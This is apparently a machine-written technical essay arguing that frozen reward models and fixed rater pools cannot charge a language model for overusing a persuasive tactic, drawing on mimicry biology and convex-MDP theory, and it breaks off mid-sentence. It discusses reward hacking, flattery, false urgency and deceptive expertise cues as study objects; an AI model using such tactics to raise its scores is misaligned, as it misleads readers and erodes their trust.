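# Frozen reward models and fixed rater pools: why they miss how often a persuasive tactic is used

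## How reward models and raters score a language model's outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward formula that an engineer wrote in advance. For language models, people compare outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model gives each output a numerical score, and developers train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. This turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

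Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this training method to work from 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave it its modern form using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to make InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In mathematics and programming, developers now mostly reward answers that a program can check. No program can check a counselling session or a short story, and Baldo, Farinhas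 and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that preference-trained reward models remain valuable for such open-ended work.

All of these systems judge one output at a time, or a few outputs to the same prompt. A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, but the opening becomes tiresome when an assistant uses it in most of its replies. Baldo and colleagues saw a counselling model go from almost no such openings to about 60% of replies while its reward-model score kept rising.

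### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over outputs $y$ for each prompt $x$. A developer first draws prompts and samples several outputs for each from the policy.

Human raters then compare the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues had raters pick the best of four because people in early experiments struggled to give a single text a consistent, fine-grained score. Ouyang and colleagues had a team of about 40 contractors rank four to nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, so about 33,000 prompts yielded many more comparisons than prompts.

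The next step fits the reward model to these comparisons. Nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ as an answer to prompt $x$. On the right, $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for an output, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. If two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts an even split among raters. If one scores 0.4 higher, the model predicts that 60% of raters will choose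 it, and if it scores 2 higher, 88%. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to pick a zero point by convention, and they shifted the scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

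Last comes the policy. Its weights $\theta$ change so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $D$ is the pool of prompts, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ in answer to $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from the pool and outputs from the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier version of the policy, usually the one this stage of training started from. The logarithm is positive when an output is more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The whole term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

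Ziegler and colleagues gave two general reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In practice the penalty is often weak. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, while Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

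In the family of score-maximising algorithms that Baldo and colleagues use, the policy writes a group of replies to one prompt (16 in their runs). The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, so it compares each reply only with others to the same prompt. The update then makes the above-average replies more likely.

### What a one-pass pipeline freezes

A developer who goes through the loop once collects preferences only once. After that, the comparisons, the reward model's weights $\phi$ and the reference model stay fixed, and only $\theta$ changes. The reward model still scores outputs that were not in its training data, but its scoring rule does not change.

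As training continues, the policy's outputs drift away from the text that raters judged. Christiano and colleagues found an early example of the consequences in the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They concluded that human feedback has to continue throughout training.

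Developers who took that advice renewed several things at once. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the fullest version as an algorithm. Each round samples fresh outputs from the latest policy, gathers new preferences on them, trains a new reward model and optimises the policy again. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a single run, each time on all the labels gathered so far. Raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts to those of the one-pass version 71% of the time, but retraining brought no gain for continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style. Bai and colleagues updated more slowly, giving crowdworkers new models roughly every week for about five weeks, which added 22,000 comparisons to the older ones.

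Developers usually keep old labels when they retrain a reward model. Meta started LLaMA 2 with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), kept them in the training data throughout. A retrained reward model therefore averages over human judgements of several policies, including some from before a given habit developed.

The raters can stay fixed too. A fixed rater pool is one group of people who work under unchanged instructions. Real projects only approximate this. Ouyang and colleagues amended their instructions as they went, and Bai and colleagues warn that their mix of crowdworkers shifted. Replacing the people may make little difference, because different people answer the same question about the same kind of text in much the same way. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their raters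 and tested them on the remaining fifth, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%.

### What the rater sees

InstructGPT's raters saw one instruction, such as a request to summarise a news article, beside one output. They gave the output a mark from 1 to 7 and ticked yes or no for each of a list of defects, such as failure to follow the instruction, violent content or harmful advice. After marking every output for that instruction, they ranked them from best to worst on a second screen. Under the written guidance for the final evaluations, raters were to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. The rule of thumb for close calls was to choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

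Bai and colleagues used a chat window instead. The crowdworker wrote a message, chose between two candidate replies, and continued the conversation from there. This gives a rater somewhat more information, because the earlier replies remain visible. If the assistant has opened its last four replies with "Okay", the rater can scroll up and see all four.

Raters who score one reply or compare two don't see replies to other people's prompts. They don't know how often "Okay" opens a reply across the policy's whole output, or how many such replies the eventual reader has already seen. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) makes the general point that standard human evaluation protocols leave out diversity because raters judge texts one at a time or in pairs. Each verdict is a per-item judgement, meaning a score or comparison that someone makes without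 seeing the policy's other outputs.

The ranking screen puts up to nine outputs side by side, but this helps less than one might expect in capturing how common a feature is. If all nine open with "Okay", the rater still has to put them in some order, and the shared opening cannot move any of them up or down. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so whatever the nine have in common drops out of the training data. Commonness could then affect the labels only through the rater's memory of earlier prompts.

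### Tactic, prevalence, reward gap and prevalence cost

A tactic is a recognisable move that an output either contains or lacks. The function $h(x,y)$ is 1 if output $y$ to prompt $x$ contains the tactic and 0 if not. In the running example, $h$ is 1 exactly when the first word of the output is "Okay". For flattery or false urgency, a person or another language model has to judge whether the output contains the tactic, but $h$ is still either 0 or 1.

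Prevalence is the share of the policy's outputs, across prompts, that contain the tactic:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,h(x,y)\,]$$

This is a property of the policy together with a pool of prompts. No single output has a prevalence.

The reward gap is how much higher an output scores with the tactic than an otherwise equal output without it. One can measure it by scoring a reply that opens with "Okay", scoring it again with only that word deleted, and subtracting the second score from the first. The average of this difference is $\Delta$. If the gap is 0.4, the reward model predicts that 60 raters in 100 would choose the version with "Okay". That is a mild preference, and a reasonable one if the word makes a counsellor sound attentive.

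Prevalence cost is how much the reward for using a tactic falls because the tactic has become more common. If the gap is $\Delta(p_0)$ when the tactic has prevalence $p_0$, and $\Delta(p_1)$ after it spreads to $p_1$ with everything else unchanged, the prevalence cost is $\Delta(p_0) - \Delta(p_1)$. For example, if the gap for "Okay" is 0.4 when 1% of replies use it and falls to 0.1 when its use spreads to 60%, the prevalence cost is 0.3. With a frozen reward model, the prevalence cost is zero because $r_\phi(x,y)$ does not take $p$ as an input.

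The causal clause in the definition rules out some similar cases. For example, a developer who tells raters to mark down every reply that opens with "Okay" will shrink the gap, perhaps below zero. This doesn't meet the definition, because the penalty for each "Okay" is the same whether one reply in a thousand opens that way or six hundred do.

The KL penalty does grow as the policy uses "Okay" more, but not necessarily enough to offset the gain in score. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its replies to each prompt this way and the policy opens 60%. Counting only the opening word, and with $\beta$ at 0.02, the penalty is about 0.10 higher for a reply that opens with "Okay" than for one that does not. That is much smaller than the gap of 0.4, so the tactic is still well rewarded. The penalty also measures distance from the reference model, so it is as large for a useful new habit as for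 a tiresome one that departs equally far. If the reference model already opened 60% of its replies with "Okay", the habit would incur no penalty. "Reward" in the definition of prevalence cost therefore means the score $r$ alone, before the KL penalty.

### Three faults that look alike

At least three different failures can lead a trained model to overuse a tactic, and they need different fixes. People tend to describe all of them as the model "hacking" its reward.

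A prediction error occurs when the reward model mispredicts what raters prefer. For example, raters may not care whether a reply starts with "Okay", but the reward model favours it because the good replies in the training data happened to start that way. Bai and colleagues measured errors of this general kind by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one model and checked them with the other. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the model used for training giving higher scores. The remedy is to ask raters about the disputed outputs and retrain the reward model.

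Sometimes the reward model predicts the raters' judgments well, but the raters misjudge the item. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, which a single click would have shown. More labels from the same people under the same conditions would reinforce the same mistake in the reward model. Giving raters more time, expertise or tools for checking helps with this kind of error.

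Prevalence blindness can remain after both repairs. The raters are right to like the reply with "Okay", and the reward model predicts that they will, but the policy still ends up with a habit that its readers resent. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) described the underlying problem before RLHF was common for language models. If one system draws on a whole set of equally good sentences and another returns the same sentence from that set every time, a judge who sees one sentence at a time cannot tell the systems apart.

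In one study, crowdworkers rated how typical single sentences seemed, and researchers combined those ratings with the systems' own probabilities to score quality and diversity separately, each on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. When the researchers set a headline-writing system to favour its most likely words, quality rose from 0.58 to 0.92 and diversity fell from 0.95 to 0.34. Judged on the human ratings alone, the system had simply improved. Diversity here is broader than how often one named tactic is used, but raters are missing the same information in both cases.

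Real cases can involve both bad individual outputs and excessive repetition. At an early stage, policies that Bai and colleagues had trained gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as urging users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. Some of that advice was bad regardless of how often it was given, and the researchers blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness. Repetition establishes prevalence blindness only if careful people would approve of the single output and object only once they learned how many others were like it.

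Retraining the reward model and collecting fresh labels are obvious ways to address prediction errors. It is much less clear whether they address the failure to account for how often a tactic is used. By the time new comparisons are collected, the policy's samples are full of "Okay" and the raters may be sick of it, which could shrink the reward gap. But the raters are still choosing the better of several replies to a single prompt. It therefore remains to be shown whether retraining or new human feedback would penalize the policy for overusing a tactic during training, and if not, what would.

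## When repeating a tactic changes what it does to an audience

Penalizing a tactic for being common is useful only if the tactic gets worse for its audience as it spreads, and many don't. Biologists have studied the same question in animals that fool their predators, and they can count both these animals and the attacks on them.

### Harmless butterflies with a dangerous pattern

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species gains protection by looking like a poisonous or dangerous one. Henry Walter Bates, an English naturalist, described it in 1862 from butterflies he had collected in the Amazon. A bird that has tasted the poisonous species avoids its wing pattern and so leaves the mimic alone too. But a bird that tries a mimic gets a good meal. The more mimics there are, the more often this happens, and the less the pattern deters birds. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning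 that a trait becomes less beneficial as it becomes more common.

Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, tested the idea with paper butterflies in two rainforests. Both forests have a butterfly that is probably distasteful and a probably edible mimic that looks almost the same. At each site the researchers put out 500 replicas of each species for four days and counted beak marks in the plasticine bodies. In Ecuador, where surveys had found 84 butterflies of the distasteful species and one mimic, birds attacked 2.0% of the distasteful species' replicas and 1.8% of the mimic's. In Costa Rica, where mimics made up 38% of the two species combined, birds attacked 6.0% of the distasteful species' replicas. They attacked 11.2% of the mimic's replicas, about the same rate as for replicas of an ordinary edible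 butterfly.

Comparing two sites is inconclusive, because the forests also differ in their birds and in the other food available. Tsurui-Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for frequency-dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, compared five Japanese islands. Some females of this swallowtail mimic a poisonous species, while others look like the males. The share of mimics was higher where the poisonous species was more common, and distance between islands, genetic relatedness and climate did not explain this pattern. An earlier survey of one island had recorded a rapid rise in the share of mimics between 1975 and 1989, after the poisonous species settled there.

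Mimicry gives swallowtails less of an advantage as mimics become more common. Mimics spread while they do better than butterflies with the plain pattern, and stop spreading when both do equally well, which leaves a stable mixture. Similarly, a persuasive tactic that becomes less effective as it becomes more common need not disappear.

The proportion of mimics at which protection fails varies. Finkbeiner and colleagues contrast their result with a 1960 experiment on starlings, in which mimics were still protected when they made up 60% of the mixture. The Costa Rican birds may have found it easier to tell the two butterfly species apart, because the white bands on their wings differ slightly. The birds kept avoiding the distasteful species and attacked the mimic. If the mimic had been an exact copy, the birds could not have distinguished the two, and the distasteful species would have lost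 protection too.

### A cue of expertise

The same arithmetic applies to messages. Suppose that people who know a subject tend to write about it in precise technical vocabulary, and that readers treat such vocabulary as a cue of expertise. Honest messages carrying the cue make up 5% of all messages. Other messages carry it deceptively, with no knowledge behind it, and these make up a share $d$ of all messages. The honest share of the cue's uses is then

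$$q = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + d}$$

Readers trust the cue as long as $q$, the share of its uses that are honest, is at least one half. If deceptive uses are 1% of all messages, 83% of uses are honest. At 5%, exactly half are honest, so readers still trust the cue. At 6%, the honest share is 45% and readers stop trusting everyone who uses the cue, including real experts.

Nobody can determine $d$ from a single message. The same paragraph would persuade readers if 4% of uses were deceptive, but not if 6% were.

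A developer who counted the tactic across all of its own policy's outputs still might not know whether trust will fail, because that also depends on the policy's share of all messages and on what other senders do. If the policy writes 20% of all messages and nobody else deceives, trust fails once more than 25% of its outputs use the cue deceptively. If it writes only 4%, it could use the cue deceptively in every message without breaking trust. But ten such policies from ten companies would together write 40% of messages, and trust would fail once each used the cue deceptively in more than 12.5% of its outputs.

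The threshold of one half is an assumption about stakes. Say a reader gains $b$ from trusting an honest message and loses $c$ from trusting a deceptive one. Trusting pays on average when $qb \geq (1-q)c$, or

$$q \geq \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If being fooled does as much harm as a good tip does good, readers need at least half of the uses to be honest. If it does nine times as much harm, as it might with medical advice, they need 90% to be honest. Trust then fails when deceptive uses exceed about 0.56% of all messages, or one in 180. For birds, by contrast, the worse mistake is to ignore a true warning, so it can make sense for them to avoid a pattern even when most of the animals that have it are harmless.

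### Cover letters and scientific prose

People discount a cue once it becomes easy to produce. In April 2023 the job platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a cover letter for a job post in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications from before and after the launch. They measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job post because, before the tool, a tailored letter suggested that the applicant had read the post and suited the work. Workers wrote about 17% of all letters with the tool, and employers could not see which ones.

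After the launch, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Workers who tailored their letters by hand therefore lost part of their advantage too, although some of them may have used other AI tools, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier. Each increase in tailoring helped less, whatever the starting level, so the decline was not simply due to more letters reaching the point where extra tailoring stopped mattering. Employers put 22% more weight on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake and favour people already established on the platform.

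This is close to a prevalence cost as defined earlier, except that the measure is employers' replies instead of a reward model's score. Once tailored letters were easy to produce, a letter with the same degree of tailoring drew fewer replies. Judged one at a time, the letters had improved, because access to the tool made them more tailored. Access may even have raised an individual worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, though that estimate is fragile.

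*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments with a similar pattern. Candidates who could use AI wrote better pitches, but the pitches became more alike, and evaluators' errors in judging expertise rose by the equivalent of 4–9%. The evaluators also asked for 6–9% more of the costlier kinds of evidence, such as background checks. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated the extreme case, a job market in which written applications carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the months after the real tool's launch.

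The nearest real case for the expertise cue is complex prose in scientific papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, scored the complexity of preprints by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication by June 2024 among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. These correlations show that complex prose was associated with opposite outcomes in two groups of papers that a busy referee might not be able to tell apart. They do not show that referees had stopped trusting complex prose.

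### Three costs of a common tactic

Reader fatigue arises when one person sees the same tactic repeatedly. The user of a counselling assistant may like the first "Okay" but resent the fortieth. Prevalence is only a rough guide to fatigue, because a prevalence of 10% could mean that every user sees "Okay" in one reply out of ten, or that a tenth of users see it in every reply and the rest never do. Fatigue isn't certain either, since experiments on repeated exposure also find that familiarity can make people like things more.

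A cue can also lose its meaning without anyone seeing it twice. An employer who reads one cover letter a year can learn from colleagues or the news that software now writes them. Direct experience probably helps, since Cui and colleagues found a larger drop among employers who had hired recently than among others. But the harm is arguably worse if readers never learn that the cue has lost its meaning. In the worked case, if deceptive uses reach 20% of all messages and readers keep trusting the cue, four out of five messages they trust are deceptive. Those readers might be satisfied, in which case even a survey of the whole audience would miss the problem.

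Shared failure is different because it does not depend on what readers think of the tactic. Imagine 1,000 people asking an assistant how to handle a tax form. If it reasons separately for each person, with a 1% chance of error each time, about ten people get bad advice, and almost never more than 25. If it gives everyone the same rule of thumb, with a 1% chance that the rule is wrong, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that everyone does. Both approaches average ten bad answers, and any single answer is equally likely to be wrong.

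Whether the shared rule is worse depends on how the damage adds up. If each error costs one person a small fine, the expected loss is the same under both approaches. If a thousand people need the same help desk in the same week, the shared error does more harm than the same number of errors spread over years. But a single widespread mistake is easier to notice and correct than many unrelated ones. A prevalence penalty makes sense only where simultaneous failures are worse than scattered ones.

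### When spreading helps

Some signals work better as they become common. In *Warning signals are under positive frequency-dependent selection in nature*, Chouteau, Arias and Joron put out artificial butterflies at Amazonian sites where different warning patterns were common. The more common a pattern was locally, the better it protected the butterflies that had it, up to a plateau that most of the established patterns had not reached. The review *Diversity in warning coloration* describes the traditional explanation as "strength in numbers", meaning that predators learn a warning faster when they meet it more often.

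Butterflies with these patterns have real chemical defences, so each additional one confirms the lesson that a Batesian mimic would contradict. Written conventions can work the same way. If an assistant marks every unchecked claim with the same short phrase, a new user may overlook the phrase, but a regular user learns exactly what it means. The convention becomes more valuable with use, so its prevalence cost is negative. If the reward gap for the phrase tracked its value to readers, the gap might be 0.1 when the phrase is rare and 0.4 when it is standard, which gives a prevalence cost of −0.3.

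A penalty for using a tactic therefore has to depend on the share of uses that are deceptive, which is harder to measure than the total number of uses. In the worked case, if honest uses of the expertise cue double from 5% to 10% of all messages, readers can tolerate deceptive uses of up to 10%. A penalty that rose with every use of technical vocabulary would discourage the experts who keep the cue reliable.

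### Hard cases

The earlier test for prevalence blindness also shows which remedy a tactic needs. If a careful reader would object to a single use, the tactic needs a per-item penalty, which lowers the score for each use, however rare. If the reader would object only to the number of uses, the penalty should depend on how common the tactic is.

False urgency is wrong from its first use. An assistant that tells a customer there are two seats left when there are two hundred has lied, even if no other output ever contains a lie. False urgency therefore needs a per-item penalty, which requires a rater who can check how many seats are left. A penalty on prevalence alone would be a poor substitute. Rare lies are the most believable, just as rare mimics are the best protected, so a policy penalized only for prevalence would have an incentive to keep lying until further lies no longer increased its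 reward.

A false claim to be a doctor belongs in the same category as false urgency. Technical vocabulary is harder to classify because a rater often cannot tell whether the writer has the knowledge it implies. When the rater can tell, a per-item penalty is enough. A penalty on prevalence is useful for the remaining cases, where each message looks fine and the harm comes only from the overall proportion of messages that use the vocabulary without the knowledge.

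Citing accurate evidence in every answer calls for neither. A relevant citation supports the claim beside it and lets the reader check it, however many other answers have citations. When all answers have citations, their presence no longer helps a reader pick out the careful answers. Tailored cover letters lost their value in that way, but they were useful mainly as a sign of something else. Padding an answer with irrelevant references is a fault in that answer. If thousands of answers rely on one study that turns out to be wrong, they all share the failure, and the remedy is to draw on more studies rather than to cite less.

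Refusing every dangerous request needs no prevalence penalty either, because the share of refusals depends mostly on what people ask. If dangerous requests rise from 1% to 30% of prompts during an attack, refusals should rise with them, and a penalty for frequent refusals would reward the policy for complying with some of those requests. Consistency also matters because people can try again. With a 99% chance of refusal on each attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic, in its constitution for its Claude models, also cites predictability and easier identification of violations as advantages of clear rules. Refusing a harmless request is a mistake in that one reply and needs a per-item penalty. The wording of refusals is a separate tactic, and a stock apology could become tiresome even when every refusal is right.

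A flattering opening can need both a per-item penalty and a prevalence penalty. Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions, of which 20 are unusually perceptive. Calling a confused question brilliant is false, and a rater who reads the question can mark the reply down, so exaggerated praise calls for a per-item penalty. A mild "Good question" is harder to fault because it is closer to a courtesy than to a claim, and few people would object to reading it once. The 20 perceptive askers learn something about their questions if the assistant says it only to them, but nobody does if it says it to all 100, and regular users also have to read past it every time. The courtesy therefore calls for a prevalence penalty, which could be close to zero while the phrase is occasional and rise as it becomes routine.

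## Why a fixed score for each item cannot charge for prevalence

A penalty for prevalence has to grow as a phrase spreads, but a frozen reward model scores the hundredth "Good question" the same as the first. A KL penalty can slow the spread of a habit, and so can comparing each output with others to the same prompt, but neither penalizes repeating the habit across prompts.

### Constant returns to a habit

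Suppose that a tactic has the same reward gap $\Delta$ on every prompt, and that using it changes nothing else about an output. If outputs without the tactic score $r_0$ on average, a policy with prevalence $p$ earns

$$J(p) = (1-p)\,r_0 + p\,(r_0 + \Delta) = r_0 + \Delta p$$

This is a straight line with slope $\Delta$. With a gap of 0.096, the tactic wins 52.4% of otherwise even comparisons, and each extra percentage point of prevalence adds 0.00096 to the average reward, whether the step is from 1% to 2% or from 98% to 99%. The best policy therefore uses the tactic in every output. The same would be true for a gap of 0.001, because the size of the gap affects how fast the tactic spreads but not its final prevalence.

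In practice the gap $\Delta(x)$ differs between prompts. The average reward is a baseline plus the average of $\Delta(x)\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the chance that the policy uses the tactic on prompt $x$. Each term involves only its own prompt, so the best policy always uses the tactic where the gap is positive and never where it is negative. If the gap is positive on 70% of prompts, the tactic's prevalence under the best policy is 70%.

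A frozen reward model can therefore raise a reply's score for saying "Good question" after a perceptive question and lower it after a confused one. It can also lower the score for the fifth "Okay" in a single chat, because the earlier replies are part of the prompt. But if perceptive questions rose from 20 to 80 in every 100, it would still raise the score for the compliment in all 80.

Compare an objective with a cost that rises with prevalence:

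$$U(p) = \Delta p - \frac{c\,p^2}{2}$$

The constant $c$ sets how steeply the penalty rises with prevalence. The marginal reward, or the gain from using the tactic slightly more, is $\Delta - cp$, which is positive while $p$ is below $\Delta/c$ and negative above it. With $\Delta = 0.096$ and $c = 0.96$, the turning point is a prevalence of 10%. The marginal reward is 0.086 when 1% of outputs contain the tactic and −0.48 when 60% do, so the prevalence penalty for spreading from 1% to 60% is about 0.57. If $c$ were smaller than $\Delta$, the turning point would be above 100% and the tactic would still spread to every output. The quadratic is the simplest curve with a marginal reward that falls as prevalence rises, and real audiences may react more abruptly.

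### A constant charge per use

Subtracting a constant from the score of every output that contains the tactic cannot produce the same effect if the gap is 0.096 on every prompt. A deduction smaller than 0.096 leaves prevalence at 100%, and a larger one reduces it to zero. A deduction of exactly 0.096 makes all levels of prevalence equally good, so the reward does not favor 10% over any other level.

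A constant charge can work when gaps vary. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.192, so the average is still 0.096, and $c$ is still 0.96. The best policy uses the tactic on the one-sixth of prompts with the largest gaps, which are those with gaps above 0.16. A frozen reward model with a constant charge of 0.16 leads to the same policy.

But someone has to know the figure of 0.16 in advance, which requires solving the prevalence problem by other means, and the figure is right only for that mix of prompts. If a new group of users raises every gap by 0.05, the best prevalence becomes 21%, but under the constant per-item penalty the actual prevalence rises to 43%.

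### The general theorem

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues proved a general result about this limitation in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021). They work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the agent takes each action in each state. For a language model that writes single replies, it is the share $d(x,y)$ of all traffic in which the prompt is $x$ and the output is $y$.

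For any fixed reward, the average reward is the sum of $r(x,y)\,d(x,y)$ over all prompts and outputs. This sum is linear in $d$, however complicated the reward model is. Many goals are not linear in $d$, such as making behaviour as varied as possible or matching an expert's overall pattern. Zahavy and colleagues study how to minimise a convex function of $d$, which is a function whose slope never falls along any straight line. The cost $cp^2/2 - \Delta p$ from the example above is convex.

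Their lemma is that, for some MDP and convex cost, no stationary reward (one that does not change over time) has the same set of best policies as the cost. For every fixed reward, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. But some goals have no deterministic solution. If the goal is to spread one's actions as evenly as possible, for example, always doing the same thing is the worst choice.

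For example, suppose the best policy uses the tactic in 10% of its replies to a single prompt. Under any fixed reward, using it in either 0% or 100% of replies is among the best options, so the reward cannot single out 10%. The lemma covers only some goals, and the constant penalty of 0.16 shows that a fixed reward can sometimes reproduce a prevalence target on one pool of prompts. The lemma does rule out a general method for turning such goals into fixed scores.

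### A second player that keeps changing the reward

Zahavy and colleagues propose a remedy: a game between two algorithms. One trains the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other, the "cost player", keeps resetting the reward. In the simplest version, the cost player averages the behaviour of all policies so far and sets the cost of each action to the slope of the overall cost at that average. For the tactic, the gap in the next round becomes $\Delta - c\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average prevalence up to then.

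Suppose the first policy never uses the tactic, and each later round trains the policy to the optimum for that round's reward. With the numbers above, the second round begins with a gap of 0.096, so the policy uses the tactic in every output. Average prevalence is then 50%, and the gap falls to −0.38. The policy stops using the tactic until the average falls below 10%. If ties go against the tactic, it appears in every output in rounds 2, 12 and 22, and in none of the rounds between.

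The average over rounds approaches 10%, as the theory predicts. With suitable learning algorithms, the shortfall from the best possible result shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. But no single round's policy is good, so to get the predicted behaviour, a developer would have to keep all the policies and pick one at random for each reply.

One way around this is to train in smaller steps. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) recomputes the reward from an estimate of current behaviour at every update, instead of training to the end against each new reward. The gap for the tactic would then shrink smoothly from 0.086 at 1% prevalence to zero at 10%, and training could stop there. *ReLOAD* (2023) modifies the game so that the last policy converges in problems with constraints such as "use the tactic in at most 10%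 of outputs". Its convergence guarantee covers the convex form of the problem, which excludes the neural networks that developers train.

In an equivalent view, described by Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, each output is one member of a very large population, and its reward depends on the population's mix. In the best mix, no member would receive a higher reward by switching. For the tactic, this is a prevalence of 10%, where outputs with and without it receive equal rewards. Swallowtail mimics settle at the same kind of balance.

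A retrained reward model fills the role of the game's cost player only if its training labels change with the tactic's prevalence. If raters still prefer the tactic in 52.4% of comparisons after it has spread, the retrained model has the same reward gap as the old one, and prevalence does not change.

Even if raters responded to prevalence, that would not be enough if the developer retrained on only the newest labels and let each round run to the end. In the example, a prevalence of 100% would produce a gap of −0.86, so the next policy would never use the tactic. The gap would then return to 0.096, and prevalence would keep swinging between 0% and 100%. Pooling old and new labels dampens these swings. If each batch of labels has a gap of $\Delta - cp$ for the policy in use at the time, the pooled gap is roughly $\Delta - c\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average prevalence across batches. This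 is the gap the cost player would choose. The common practice of keeping old labels could therefore help, provided that raters' preferences shift with prevalence.

The cost player also needs an estimate of how the policy behaves overall. Zahavy and colleagues call estimating this from samples the main challenge. It is fairly easy for one named tactic, since a count over 1,000 outputs would estimate a prevalence of 10% to within about two percentage points. Determining the cost curve is harder. If trust collapses suddenly at some threshold, as in the example of technical vocabulary, the cost may not be convex. When it isn't, the game gives only upper and lower bounds on the best achievable result.

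### What the KL penalty charges for

Çelikok and colleagues list reinforcement learning with a KL penalty among the non-linear objectives, so the straight-line argument does not cover it. The penalty needs a separate calculation.

Fix one prompt. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the reference model uses the tactic on it and $p$ the chance that the policy does. Assume that, apart from the gap $\Delta$, the reference model's outputs with and without the tactic have the same spread of scores. The best policy then raises or lowers the tactic as a whole, and the objective for this prompt is, up to a constant,

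$$\Delta p - \beta\left[\,p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) makes the same reduction, from a KL penalty over whole outputs to one over strategies, for models that learn to solve problems. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

and therefore

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

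The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of using the tactic, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Training multiplies these odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general rule behind this result. Under the best policy, each output's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

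For a gap of 0.096, the results are as follows.

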